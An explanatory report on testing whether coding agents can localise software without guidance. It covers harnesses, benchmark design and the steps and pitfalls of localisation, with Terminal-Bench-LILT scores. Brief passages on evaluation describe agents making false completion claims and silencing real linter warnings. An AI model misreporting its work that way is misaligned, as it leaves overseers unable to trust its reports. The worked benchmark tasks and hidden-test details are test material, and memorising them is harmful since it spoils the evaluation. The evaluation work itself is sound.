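# Testing whether a coding agent can localise software unaided

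## What unaided software localisation is

Software localisation is the adaptation of a program to the language, formats and rules of a particular market. It has usually taken a team of programmers to prepare the code, translators to supply the text, and testers to try the result in each language. Coding agents, AI systems that read and change whole programs, make it possible to hand the entire job to a machine. Suppose a company sells stationery through a web application that exists only in English. Someone starts an agent in the source code folder and types, "make this work for our customers in Germany and Egypt".

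Unaided software localisation means adapting software for another language and region from a request that leaves nearly everything open, with no person supplying the steps, filling the gaps or catching mistakes along the way. For example, a German reader expects 1.234,56 € where the English page shows €1,234.56. Arabic runs from right to left, so the menu has to change sides. Arabic also uses six number categories to choose a noun's form, so code that only adds an "s" to "notebook" breaks. Prices need the right tax and perhaps another currency.

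### One run, from request to report

A coding agent is a language model and a harness working in a loop until the model stops or the budget runs out. The model only produces text. The harness is software that acts on that text, gives the model tools for searching files, editing them and running commands, and controls the model's input at each step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as this layer around the model. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, and Codex is OpenAI's.

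*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. Codex would put the company's sentence at the end of a prompt, after a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, any standing instructions from the user's settings and project files, and the name of the current folder. The model can then request a tool call, such as a search for English text in the page templates. Codex runs the search, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This may happen hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call.

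That closing message may be a report ("The shop now supports German and Arabic") or a question ("Should Egyptian customers pay in pounds?"). Codex returns control to the user in both cases. In a test where nobody is there to answer, a sensible question ends the run before the work is done, and a grader that looks only at the code records a failure.

Any claim that an agent worked without instructions has to account for the text that its harness adds. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads a project's CLAUDE.md, which holds the team's written conventions, along with notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. If CLAUDE.md tells the agent to keep all text in translation files, the agent has more guidance than the ten-word request gives it. Notes from a first attempt can also help the agent in a second. A result depends on both the model and the harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying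 evals for AI agents* points out, so the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

A long localisation job can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Near that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary that may omit detailed early instructions. An agent that chose the formal German *Sie* early in the job may later have to recover that decision from the files.

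### Localisation, internationalisation and some false friends

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) distinguishes localisation from internationalisation in *Localization vs. Internationalization*. Localisation adapts a product to the language, culture and other requirements of a target market, or locale. It includes translation as well as changes to number and date formats, currency, sorting order, colours and legal requirements. Sometimes the program's logic also has to change because a country does its accounts differently. Internationalisation is the design work that makes localisation easy, such as keeping text separate from code, handling every script and taking formats from a library. Programmers shorten the two words to l10n and i18n, after the number of letters they leave out.

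In code, a locale is usually a pair of language and region, such as de-DE for German in Germany, de-AT for German in Austria, or ar-EG for Arabic in Egypt. The region matters because conventions can differ between regions that share a language. For example, the Swiss write 1’234.56 where Germans write 1.234,56.

A well-internationalised program needs little more than new translations and settings for each new locale, but an application built only for English speakers tends to need much more. Slator's *How GitLab Uses AI for Internationalization and Localization*, an article in a language-industry trade publication, lists the usual gaps: hard-coded strings (text for the user written directly in the source code), missing plural forms, wrong date and number formats, and layouts that break in right-to-left languages. The article describes an agent feature from GitLab, a software development platform,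 labelled "Translate Application to Another Language". The agent moves strings into translation files and sets up the formatting, but does not translate them. Products with similar labels may therefore do quite different parts of the job. The company's customers in Cairo need both this work and the translation, so unaided localisation has to include any internationalisation the program still lacks.

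Software researchers also use "localisation" to mean fault localisation, which is finding the place in the code that causes a bug. This is unrelated to adapting software for different countries. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures the "localization recall" and "localization precision" of coding agents. Recall is the share of known corrections that the agent's edits match, and precision is the share of the agent's edits that match a known correction.

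Related terms can also mislead. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering*, use "code translation" to mean rewriting a program in another programming language. Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026) observe in *Terminal-Bench-LILT* that many "multilingual" coding benchmarks vary the programming language but keep the instructions in English. *BabelArena* (2026) does use "software localization" in the sense that concerns the stationery company: separating translatable text from program logic, then testing whether the software works in a given language and region.

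### Three senses of "without instructions"

An agent can lack instructions in three ways. It may have a goal but no steps, a goal with unstated requirements, or no request at all. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method, mostly test one of these at a time.

An agent given a goal but no steps knows what the finished product must do and has to work out how to build it. The company would list every requirement, down to the tax rates, but not which files to change. Most coding benchmarks work like this. SWE-bench Pro, for example, takes changes that programmers made to real projects, describes the result and leaves the code to the agent. One of its tasks is to add locale detection to Ansible, a tool for administering computers. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares two hints for this task. The short hint gives the new function's name, file and parameters,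 because the tests will call the function by that name. The full hint, thirteen times as long, adds the command to run, the locales to prefer and the error to raise. It leaves the agent little to work out, and success is evidence of planning only to the extent that the description omits the plan.

The company's actual sentence gives a goal but omits most of the requirements. Researchers call such requests underspecified. Terminal-Bench-LILT, from the company LILT, tests how agents handle them in ten languages. Native-speaking programmers wrote its 300 tasks as ordinary engineering problems and had to leave the local difficulty unstated. In one task, the agent has to fit Japanese log lines into a terminal 40 columns wide. Some Japanese text contains invisible characters that take up no column, and the agent has to know this without being told.

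*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests how agents handle underspecified requests outside localisation, using 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems. The environment and the safe action stay fixed, while the requests vary in how clearly they state the intent and the target. The scoring separates safe success from acting on the wrong target and from doing more than the request covered. Terminal-Bench-LILT rewards an agent for supplying what the user left out, whereas this benchmark penalises it for guessing beyond what the user allowed, so an agent that confidently fills every gap could do well on the first and badly on the second. The company needs an agent that does well on both, because it wants German number formats without having to ask but may not want the agent to switch the live shop to Egyptian pounds.

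In the strictest sense, software localisation is unaided only if nobody asks for it. An agent that looks after the shop would see orders from Cairo failing repeatedly at the address form and would propose an Arabic version. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) distinguish proactivity, which is deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt, from autonomy, which is acting without supervision. An agent could work alone on the ten-word request for ten hours and show a great deal of autonomy but no proactivity. They put agents that run on a schedule or a preset event on a middle level of proactivity, below agents that watch events continuously, weigh the benefit of speaking up against the disruption of interrupting, and sometimes choose to stay silent.

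Existing tests come close to this sense of "unaided" but do not meet it. Active-SWE removes the bug report, but its standard instruction still asks the agent to fix bugs and names the files to inspect. *PROBE* (2026) has the agent search a whole code repository, but the evaluator asks it to look for bugs. Bui and Evangelopoulos outline a way to evaluate proactive agents but report no measurements. A test of unaided localisation would also need some projects where adding a language makes no sense. Otherwise, an agent that proposed one for every project would get full marks.

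### How a benchmark task works

An evaluator could turn the company's request into a benchmark task with Harbor, a framework for running agents on such tasks. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes the parts of a task. The instruction file would hold the request. The environment, typically a container isolated from the rest of the computer, would hold the English-only application and the software it needs. After the agent's attempt, a test script called the verifier checks whether the agent did the job and writes a reward to a file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The evaluator can add a reference solution to show that the task is solvable and that the verifier accepts a correct answer.

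Hidden tests are checks that the agent cannot see while it works. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) adds the grading material only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot tailor its code to the tests. Benchmarks made from real projects use two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original program and pass on a correct solution, such as a test that checks for 1.234,56 € on the German price page. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original program and must still pass afterwards, so they can catch changes that break the English shop. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* counts a task as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

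Even then, a pass guarantees only what the tests check. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-made task as three nested sets of behaviour. The tests cover part of what the request requires, and the reference solution does everything required plus some things its author chose. A solution can therefore pass while failing a requirement the tests don't cover. It can also differ harmlessly from the reference, for example in where it puts the language menu.

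*Relic* (2026) states the general principle that an evaluator may hide test cases but should not hide requirements. If the request asks for JSON and CSV support, an unusual JSON file is a fair hidden test, but requiring YAML support is not. A benchmark like Terminal-Bench-LILT, however, is meant to test things the request never mentions. To keep this fair, Kim and colleagues require that an agent can infer every tested behaviour from the instruction, the data or common knowledge in the target country. They also limit each challenge to what they can test. Czech rules on where a line may break form a closed set, so the instruction shows a few and hidden sentences test the rest. Germany keeps adding exceptions to its VAT rates, so that task fixes a product list and uses the law as of 1 January 2026.

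Yao and colleagues use the tested models to decide which unstated requirements a reader can infer. If more than half of the models usually leave a requirement out, they blame the request; otherwise, they count the omission against the solution. They concede that models may recognise a requirement and skip it, or share a misreading. This is a serious weakness for localisation. If most models lack knowledge of an Egyptian convention and so leave it out, the omission counts against none of them, though any programmer in Cairo would report a bug. Native speakers are better judges here, but they have to be found for every locale. Even they can't infer some requirements. Egyptian websites use both Western and Eastern Arabic digits, so a fair verifier would accept either unless the company had stated a preference.

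Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Each attempt is a trial, and the pass rate is the share of trials that pass. LILT's public leaderboard, the *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, uses five trials per task. Across 300 tasks, that makes 1,500 trials for each model, and a model that passed 750 would have a pass rate of 50%.

If the reward is 1 or 0, a shop with flawless German and one misplaced Arabic menu scores 0, the same as a shop the agent never touched. Harbor also accepts several measures, so an evaluator could score the German and Egyptian versions separately. It can split a task into steps too, each with its own instruction and tests. The steps show how far the agent got, but they give it part of the plan, so it is no longer working from a goal alone.

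### What an evaluator can observe of self-direction

An evaluator can check whether an agent's behaviour was self-directed by examining the trajectory and the outcome. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results in one run. The outcome is the state of the application afterwards.

The trajectory shows whether the agent chose its own steps. If it searched the code for hard-coded strings before editing anything, and neither the request nor a project file had told it to, it chose that step itself. Evidence that the agent noticed unstated requirements can appear in the outcome, such as correct Arabic plurals that nobody asked for, or in the trajectory, such as a question about currency. The commands it ran show whether it checked its work, for example by opening the Arabic checkout page after its last edit and looking at it. A claim in the final report that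 it tested everything is much weaker evidence.

Who decides when the work is finished depends on the set-up. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts ways of running Claude Code by what the user hands over. In an ordinary turn, the model itself judges that it has finished. With the goal command, the user writes a finishing condition. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks that condition and sends the agent back to work if it is not met, up to a limit on turns. These runs may produce better software, but they give little evidence that the agent can tell when a job is done. Anthropic also suggests giving the agent a written procedure that makes it open each changed page, click the new controls and read the browser's error log. An agent that follows this procedure has likewise not shown that it would make these checks unprompted.

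A tester needs to compare the agent's last message with the outcome. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether the database holds a reservation. For the stationery shop, a false completion claim would be a report that Arabic support is ready while the checkout page still shows error messages in English.

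## The steps of a localisation job and the ability each needs

To check an agent's claim that it has finished a localisation job, we need to know what the job includes. An invented example shows the parts. A chain of physiotherapy practices is opening in Germany and Egypt, and its patients book appointments through a web application. One part of the application runs in the browser, a server stores the bookings, and a background program emails confirmations and reminders. Users see 600 strings (pieces of text in the program), all in English. The owner asks a coding agent to make the application available in German (de-DE) and Arabic (ar-EG) and gives no further instructions.

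The job's ten steps require different abilities. An agent can write excellent German and still leave every reminder email in English, because translating a sentence and tracing data through a server are unrelated skills.

### Surveying the code and choosing a library

The agent first has to find out where text comes from. Most of the 600 strings are in page templates, but others are in server error messages and email templates. The names of treatments, such as "First consultation", may be stored in the database, where searching the source code will not find them. An agent that reads only the templates would then produce a German booking page with an English treatment menu. This step needs exploration and planning, because the agent must read enough of an unfamiliar program to list every source of text before changing any of them.

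Surveying a large system is a project in itself. *Software Internationalization and Localization* (Xia, Lo and colleagues, 2013) describes reworking a financial system of 30 modules and more than 5 million lines of C and C++ at State Street, an American bank. The team first ranked the source code to find the important parts, then extracted from those parts the patterns that needed changing. A tool could rewrite "convertible" patterns without help, but a developer had to check the code around "suspicious" ones. Software changed 79.76% of the 504,000 modified lines, and people changed the remaining 102,000 or so. User acceptance testing and the move into live use turned up 0.000218 bugs per modified line, or roughly 110, counting only those noticed in these two stages. The results suggest that pattern-matching tools could already do much of this work well by 2013, so the suspicious cases are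 a better test of an agent.

The agent also uses the survey to choose a library, the ready-made code that will look up translations and format values. It should check whether the project already has one, and whether the library works both in the browser and on the server and can handle Arabic plurals. A careless choice can cause visible errors in messages. Android Developers' *MessageFormat*, a reference page from Google, notes that Java's standard message formatter has no plural support and treats every apostrophe as the start of literal text. With that formatter, the message "You can't cancel within {0} hours" reaches the patient as "You cant cancel within {0} hours", missing both the apostrophe and the number.

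The formatter in ICU (International Components for Unicode), a widely used set of free libraries, supports plurals and handles ordinary apostrophes. Its successor, a new standard, is part of ICU's C and Java versions and will soon reach JavaScript's internationalisation library, according to Unicode's *MessageFormat 2*. The two use different syntax, so an agent that mixes examples of both from its training data will write messages that fail.

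### Telling text for users from everything else

Programs contain many strings that users never see. In the booking application, "Choose a time" is for patients, "slot lookup failed" goes to a log for engineers, "btn-primary" names a visual style, and "confirmed" is a status in the database. *Locating Need-to-Externalize Constant Strings for Software Internationalization with Generalized String-Taint Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) examined seven open-source Java programs whose developers had added other languages late. In these programs, 11% to 42% of the strings in the code needed to move to translation files. At those rates, the application's 600 strings for translation would be among roughly 1,400 to 5,500 strings in total.

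Translating too much can do more damage than translating too little. Suppose the server selects a patient's bookings by checking whether the status equals "confirmed". If the agent changes that word to "bestätigt", the check fails for every record in the database, and the patient sees an empty list of appointments. A reviewer looking for leftover English would miss the error because the page contains none. To avoid this, the agent has to trace each string through the program to see where it is used.

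Wang and colleagues built a tool that does this tracing. It starts from a list of the library functions that put text on the screen, finds every call to them, and works backwards to the strings that supply the text. This is difficult because programs join strings and split them again on the way. In Risk, a computer version of the board game, one part of the program sends the message "CARD wildcard" and another splits it at the space. "CARD" identifies the type of message and only "wildcard" appears on the player's screen, but ordinary data-flow analysis would mark both words for translation.

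String-taint analysis, a security research technique for finding which parts of a string come from an untrusted source, models how strings are joined and split and marks only "wildcard". The tool also looks for code that compares a translatable word with another string, because translating only one side would break the comparison. It follows strings across a network connection and discards trivial ones such as bare numbers.

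The tool found every string that needed translation in one of the seven programs and missed 46 of 3,983 in the other six. It also flagged 212 strings that should have stayed as they were, mostly visible text that has no translation, such as file extensions, font names and the names of television channels. The miss count is somewhat low because the reference list included only strings that developers had moved or that the tool found and the researchers confirmed, which left out any string that both the developers and the tool overlooked.

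The human developers left far more strings hard-coded. Their first internationalised versions still had 1,696 hard-coded strings that the tool caught, and the developers moved 1,429 of these in later versions. In the 3D editor ArtOfIllusion, they left 746 of 1,221 strings for later versions. Lack of time may explain some of this, but users still saw the results. The German version of the game MegaMek showed the label "Bewegung:" followed by the English word "Tracked", because the two halves came from different parts of the code. Such half-translated lines are a typical sign that someone traced a string only part of the way through the code.

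Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Locating need-to-translate constant strings in web applications* that tracing strings into the generated HTML is not enough to find those that need translation, because HTML contains much that the browser never displays. In the booking application, "Book now" and "btn-primary" end up in the same line of HTML, but the patient sees only "Book now".

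Human errors may also be a poor guide to agents' errors. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), a study of open-source contributors who disclosed their use of ChatGPT, warns that the model could make different internationalisation mistakes from the ones developers typically make by hand. It gives no measured error rate, but an evaluator who tests only for known human mistakes would not find out whether agents make different ones.

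### From strings to messages

Once the agent knows which strings matter, it moves them out of the code. Each string gets a key, and the program looks up the text for that key in the user's language:

```
Before:   <button>Book now</button>
After:    <button>{t("booking.submit")}</button>
English:  "booking.submit": "Book now"
German:   "booking.submit": "Jetzt buchen"
```

Each of these edits is easy, but the agent needs consistency to make the same kind of change 600 times without slipping. If a key is in the code but missing from the file, the button may read "booking.submit". If the agent gives every occurrence of "Open" the same key, German has to use one word both for opening a document and for a practice that is open for business, and a button ends up labelled "Geöffnet" instead of "Öffnen".

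Strings can also remain in English without triggering an error. Agents in Xcode, Apple's programming environment, can add a language and translate an app's text, but Apple's *Localizing your app using agents* warns that Xcode may omit strings in code that does not use Apple's functions for translatable text.

Long instructions can reduce consistency. An engineer at Sierra, which sells AI for customer service, describes in *AI-native product localization* how the agents began to repeat mistakes that the written guidance explicitly ruled out. The engineer traced this to the guidance, which had grown with every correction until the model no longer reliably used the later parts. The remedy was shorter files, loaded only when relevant.

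Moving strings is not enough for sentences that the program glues together from pieces. The booking application might contain this line:

```
"You have " + n + " appointment" + (n === 1 ? "" : "s") + " on " + day + "."
```

It joins five fragments and adds an "s" unless the number is 1. If the agent translates the fragments and leaves the structure alone, a German patient reads "Sie haben 3 Termins", which is wrong because the plural of *Termin* is *Termine*. No choice of words for the fragments can repair the sentence in every language, since translators cannot reorder the pieces. The agent has to replace the whole expression with one message. In ICU's MessageFormat syntax, the English version becomes:

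```
{count, plural,
  =0    {You have no appointments on {day, date, ::dMMMM}.}
  one   {You have # appointment on {day, date, ::dMMMM}.}
  other {You have # appointments on {day, date, ::dMMMM}.}}
```

The words `count` and `day` are placeholders for values that the program supplies. The library picks the line that fits the count and prints the number in place of `#`. The code `::dMMMM` requests a day and a full month name and leaves their order and punctuation to the locale. A German translator can now put the date first:

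```
{count, plural,
  =0    {Am {day, date, ::dMMMM} haben Sie keine Termine.}
  one   {Am {day, date, ::dMMMM} haben Sie einen Termin.}
  other {Am {day, date, ::dMMMM} haben Sie # Termine.}}
```

Unicode's *Formatting Messages*, in the ICU guide, advises against shortening a message by putting only the noun inside the plural brackets and writing the rest of the sentence once. A translator who sees a fragment may not know how it fits the sentence, or whether they can move other words that change with the number into the brackets. In German, for example, an adjective before the noun also changes, from "einen neuen Termin" to "3 neue Termine". Keeping all the variants in one message also keeps them with one translator, since commercial translation systems often send different messages to different people.

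The agent therefore needs to recognise which parts of an English sentence depend on English grammar, and to write exact syntax. Sierra's engineer reports that the agents were generally very good at this work but still made small errors: incorrectly joined strings, faulty ICU syntax, and awkward possessives around names. For example, "{name}'s appointment" is awkward to translate directly into German because German forms the possessive of "Klaus" differently from that of "Anna", but "Termin von {name}" works for both.

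Syntax errors tend to leave curly brackets on the screen. ICU treats an apostrophe directly before a curly bracket as the start of literal text, so the message "Cancel '{service}'?" appears as "Cancel {service}?", without the name of the treatment. If the agent translates a placeholder along with the text, turning {day} into {tag}, the program has no value for {tag} and displays "{tag}".

### Supplying every plural category

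English and German each need two plural categories, called *one* and *other*. Japanese needs only *other*, and Arabic needs six. The lists come from the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), Unicode's collection of language and regional conventions. Unicode's *Plural Rules* puts two numbers in different categories if replacing one with the other forces another word in the sentence to change, as with "1 day" and "2 days" in English. The table gives the Arabic rules from Unicode's *Language Plural Rules*, with the phrase for "appointments" added.

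| Category | Whole numbers it covers | Arabic phrase |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | لا مواعيد (*lā mawāʿīd*) |
| one | 1 | موعد واحد (*mawʿid wāḥid*) |
| two | 2 | موعدان (*mawʿidān*) |
| few | last two digits 03 to 10, such as 5 or 103 | 5 مواعيد (*mawāʿīd*) |
| many | last two digits 11 to 99, such as 15 or 111 | 15 موعدًا (*mawʿidan*) |
| other | the rest, such as 100 or 202 | 100 موعد (*mawʿid*) |

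Suppose that 40 of the application's 600 strings contain a count. The other 560 need one version in each language, but these 40 need 80 versions in German and up to 240 in Arabic. The German file therefore holds 640 texts and the Arabic file up to 800. An agent that checks its work by comparing the number of entries would find a mismatch even if both translations were correct.

The usual mistake is to copy the two English plural categories into Arabic. ICU accepts this because it requires only *other*, which it uses in place of any missing category. A patient with two appointments then sees the noun form used with 100. This doesn't cause a crash or fail any test of the English version, so the agent has to know the language's rules or look them up. The agent can also make mistakes by taking the category names literally. In Belarusian, *one* also covers 21, 31 and 101, so a message that hard-codes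 the digit 1 in that category would report 21 bookings as 1.

Locize's *When coding agents translate your app* (2026) makes a related claim, that agents produce the extra forms correctly for one message at a time but inconsistently when translating many. Locize sells a system for managing translations and gives no counts, but an evaluator can easily test the claim by checking all 40 messages to see whether the fortieth is as complete as the first.

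### Dates, numbers and money

The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, so a patient who misreads it may miss an appointment. German readers expect 3 April to be written as 03.04.2026, and the time as 14:30 rather than 2:30 PM. In Egypt the calendar week starts on Saturday, so in a booking calendar that starts on Monday, the days aren't where patients expect them.

The agent should not write these formats by hand. ICU's guide recommends named styles or skeletons such as `::dMMMM`, and discourages literal patterns such as DD.MM.YYYY, which translators can get wrong. Companies often translate into a single general Arabic and serve it in many countries, so one translator's literal pattern would appear in all of them. Even month names differ between these countries, with January called *yanāyir* in Egypt and *kānūn al-thānī* in Lebanon. A formatter that knows the user's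 region takes the correct format and month names from CLDR's data.

If an agent converts some values through the library and leaves others alone, the page will mix formats. Formatters commonly use Eastern Arabic digits for Egypt by default, so a count may appear as ٣ beside a time typed into the template as 15:30. The agent must also make forms accept local formats. A German patient will type a birth date as 04.03.1985, and a form that expects the month first may reject it or store 3 April instead of 4 March.

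Localising prices takes judgement as well as knowledge. As with the stationery shop, whether to charge in Egyptian pounds is the owner's decision, and an agent that turns €45 into 45 pounds by swapping the currency symbol offers the treatment at a small fraction of its price. Time zones are also easy to get wrong, because ar-EG describes a person's language and conventions, not where the appointment takes place, so an Egyptian patient booking in Berlin needs to see Berlin time.

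### Translating with context and consistent terms

"Close" can label a button that shuts a window or a practice near the patient. German needs "Schließen" for the first and "In der Nähe" for the second. A translator who receives only a list of strings has to guess, but a coding agent can open the source file and see how the word is used. Sierra's system recorded where each string came from, sent a model the surrounding lines of code, and stored the resulting description beside the string for translation. An agent that exports 600 strings to a file and translates them from that file alone loses this context, and can put "Schließen" above a list of nearby practices.

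Translations that are each good can still be inconsistent with one another. Locize describes an agent that translates "subscription" as "Abo" in one release and "Abonnement" in another. In the booking application, "appointment" might become "Termin" on one page and "Buchung" on the next, leaving patients unsure whether these are the same thing. Mixing German's formal and informal words for "you", with "Sie" on the booking page and "du" in the reminder, also looks like a mistake. Locize attributes inconsistency to each run of an agent starting from an empty context. That is only partly true of harnesses that load project files and saved notes, and Apple recommends keeping a glossary and a list of untranslatable strings in such files. An agent working unaided would have to create the glossary itself and then use it.

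*BabelArena* offers some evidence that shared terms matter. Its workflow for translating agent benchmarks separates text to leave untouched, text to translate freely, and text to translate once and reuse everywhere. In the booking application, the status "confirmed" is the first kind, a welcome paragraph is the second, and treatment names are the third. When the researchers translated 40 tasks into Chinese one field at a time, 8 tasks had broken references, such as a name that no longer matched across files. A shared list of terms reduced this to 3, and adding checks by several models and human review reduced it to 1, using 3.35 times the original number of tokens. The tasks were benchmark environments, and the numbers are small, but a web application has the same kind of links between its database, pages and emails.

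### Mirrored pages and longer words

On the Arabic pages the menu changes sides, text aligns right and the "back" arrow points the other way. The agent can switch the direction with one attribute in the HTML, but this doesn't affect styles that fix a position as "left" or "right". The agent has to find those styles and rewrite them in terms of the start and end of a line. Some things should stay as they are, including logos and pictures of clocks. Inside Arabic text, browsers arrange space-separated groups of digits from right to left, so the practice's phone number appears with its groups in reverse order unless the code marks it as left-to-right.

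German text can also be too long for the layout. "Reschedule" has 10 characters and "Termin verschieben" has 18, so a button sized for the English word may cut the German off or push whatever is next to it onto a new line. Apple also advises checking height, because letters in some languages clip at the top or bottom of a box sized for English.

Here the agent needs to see the rendered result. Code that looks correct can still produce overlapping text, and an agent without a browser or screenshots has to predict the layout from style rules. Methods for testing layout and the other failures are part of checking the finished product.

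### Carrying the language beyond the page

When a patient chooses Arabic in the browser, the pages change at once, so the feature can seem to work even if the server doesn't have the language choice. The server needs that choice, for example, to send an error message when someone else has just taken the 14:30 slot. If it returns "This slot is no longer available", the Arabic page will display the message in English. The server could instead return a short code and let the page supply the wording.

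Reminder emails are harder because a background program sends them at night, when no browser is connected, so the language has to be in the patient's record. If the agent stored it only in the browser, the program sends the emails in English, even if the website passed every test. Similarly, a server that stores finished pages to save time, without recording their language, may send the Arabic version to the next German visitor.

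This step requires the ability to follow one piece of information through several programs. Wang and colleagues needed a separate analysis for text that crosses a network. They also describe how human teams lose track of information when the programmers of the inner logic assume that a value will never reach the screen and the interface programmers later display it. A single agent does not divide the work this way, but it can make the same mistake by working on one file at a time.

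The last step is to add a check for new text, because developers will go on adding buttons and some would otherwise be in English only. A linter, a program that scans code for patterns the team wants to avoid, can reject new hard-coded strings. Sierra's engineer had a model write a linter rule for this and ran it after converting the code. Some of the remaining warnings were strings the agents had missed, but most were false, and the engineer refined the rule to remove the false alarms. An agent working alone would have to tell the two apart itself. It might silence real warnings along with false ones, or write a rule that covers page templates but not emails. Such a mistake would become visible weeks later, for example when a new button appears in English on the Arabic page.

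The owner asked only for two languages, so an evaluator has to decide in advance whether to reward an agent for adding a linter. Adding a linter depends on the ability to foresee how other people will change the program, and a test that ends when the pages look right will not detect that ability.

| Step | Ability | Typical failure | Sign on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the code and choose a library | Exploring an unfamiliar program and planning | Overlooks text in the database | English treatment menu on a German page |
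| Separate user text from other strings | Tracing data through the program | Translates a word that the code compares | Empty list of appointments |
| Move strings to translation files | Making one kind of edit hundreds of times without slips | Uses a key that has no entry | Button reads "booking.submit" |
| Replace glued fragments with whole messages | Spotting English grammar in code; exact syntax | Keeps the English "s", or breaks a placeholder | "3 Termins", or "{service}" in brackets |
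| Supply every plural category | Knowing or looking up the language's rules | Copies the two English categories into Arabic | Two appointments with the noun form for 100 |
| Format dates, numbers and money | Using locale data; recognising a business decision | Writes patterns by hand, or swaps the currency symbol | Ambiguous 03/04/2026, or a price far too low |
| Translate | Reading context; keeping to earlier choices | Picks the wrong sense, or changes terms | "Schließen" above nearby practices; "Sie" and "du" mixed |
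| Adapt the layout | Judging the page as it appears | Leaves fixed positions and widths | Menu on the wrong side; cut-off German button |
| Carry the locale through server, emails and errors | Following one value through several programs | Stores the choice only in the browser | Reminder email in English |
| Add a check against new hard-coded strings | Foreseeing later changes | Covers only part of the code | New English button weeks later |

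## Benchmarks that test localisation work

Researchers have tested some of the ten steps but barely tested others. The two benchmarks that come closest to testing the whole job both date from the summer of 2026. Terminal-Bench-LILT tests whether an agent's code respects local conventions, such as plural rules, calendars and the width of Japanese characters. PolyWorkBench, from researchers at Tencent and Beijing Jiaotong University, tests office work that spans several languages, with localisation as one of its five fields. Neither requires the agent to turn a complete English application into a working German or Arabic one.

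### How Terminal-Bench-LILT tests local knowledge

The benchmark has 30 tasks in each of ten languages: Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Turkish and Chinese. In every task, the agent writes a script that solves a practical problem with the data in its container. Kim and colleagues asked the task writers to choose problems that a programmer in the country could plausibly meet at work, to make the difficulty come from the language or region with little added by ordinary engineering, and to leave the local difficulty out of the instruction.

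The third principle could easily turn the benchmark into a quiz. To prevent this, an agent must be able to infer every tested behaviour, and two further rules make that requirement stricter. Anything a task depends on must be widely known among ordinary adults or programmers in the country, which excludes a traffic rule that applies in only one state. If a task involves law or medicine, its instruction must cite or attach the exact reference.

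A German task on value-added tax is a borderline case under these rules. The agent has to correct a script that sorts products into the 7% and 19% rates. The script matches keywords, which fails on German compound nouns because the last part of the word decides the rate. Milk is taxed at 7%, for example, but a *Milchkanne* (milk can) is taxed at 19%. The task tests some tax law as well as German, because every German reader knows that a *Milchkanne* is a can, but far fewer could list the goods that qualify for 7%.

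Each task's author judged what counts as common knowledge, followed by a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) and two rounds of human reviewers. The reviewers were research scientists, engineers and experienced task authors, and the stated selection criteria do not include speaking the task's language. For an Arabic task, the author may therefore have been the only native speaker who judged what an Egyptian programmer would take for granted. The review still rejected about a quarter of the tasks.

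Each verifier checks basics such as whether the script exists, runs the script on the files the agent has seen, and runs it on new input. The instruction has to warn the agent that the supplied files are only examples. The Czech line-breaking task, for example, shows the agent that a one-letter preposition such as *k* must not end a line, but tests other rules only with hidden sentences.

### The Japanese log task, worked through

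A network operations team in Tokyo prints its status logs on a 40-column terminal, and the agent has to write a script that wraps the lines to fit. The instruction includes removing the codes that colour the text and converting halfwidth katakana, a narrow form of one of the Japanese scripts, to the normal width. The agent has to work out for itself how to measure a line.

If a line begins with "[WARN] " and continues in kanji, the prefix's 7 characters fill 7 of the 40 columns and leave 33. Each kanji fills 2 columns, so 16 fit and the line ends at column 39, because the script may not split a kanji across the edge. A script that counts characters, as Python's `len()` does, would put 33 kanji on the line and run to column 73.

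The invisible characters in the logs are variation selectors, which specify how to draw the kanji before them and often appear in names. `len()` counts them too.

The katakana conversion can go wrong in a different way. Programmers commonly do it with NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that replaces variant characters with their usual forms. One call converts all the katakana, but it also replaces the character 神 wherever the log uses its rarer code (U+FA19) instead of the common one (U+795E). The two look identical on the screen, so the team would not notice that the script had altered text it was only supposed to wrap. The hidden tests check for this replacement.

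Kim and colleagues rate the task as medium, which means that six models together passed between a third and two thirds of their 30 trials on it. Little of this knowledge applies to a web page, where the browser measures the text. But an agent localising the physiotherapy application still has to check whether a standard function gives the right answer in the new language.

### What the models scored

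LILT (2026) published its first scores in August. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 63.1% of its trials, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 61.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 60.2%. GPT-5.4 passed 31.2%. All the models ran in the same harness, Terminus 2, but each used its maker's default amount of reasoning, which may account for part of the difference between their scores.

The 52 tasks that Kim and colleagues class as internationalisation are the most relevant here. They cover the rules that a localised application needs most: plurals, number and date formats, right-to-left text and the joining of Arabic letters. GPT-5.5 passed 63.5% of its trials on them, Claude Opus 4.8 60.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.4%. With five trials per task, that is 165, 158 and 157 passes out of 260, too close to rank the models.

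Text handling was the hardest category, with scores of 53% to 56%. One of its tasks concerns duplicate accounts in a Turkish customer database. Turkish has both a dotted *i* and a dotless *ı*, and the lower case of "I" is "ı". Python's lower-case function returns "i", so a script that relies on it can fail to match two spellings of the same user name. The models did better at converting text between forms (65% to 71%), where standard libraries usually give the right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that models do worst where the default tool is wrong and they have to supply the rule themselves. This fits the scores, but the text-handling category has only 18 tasks.

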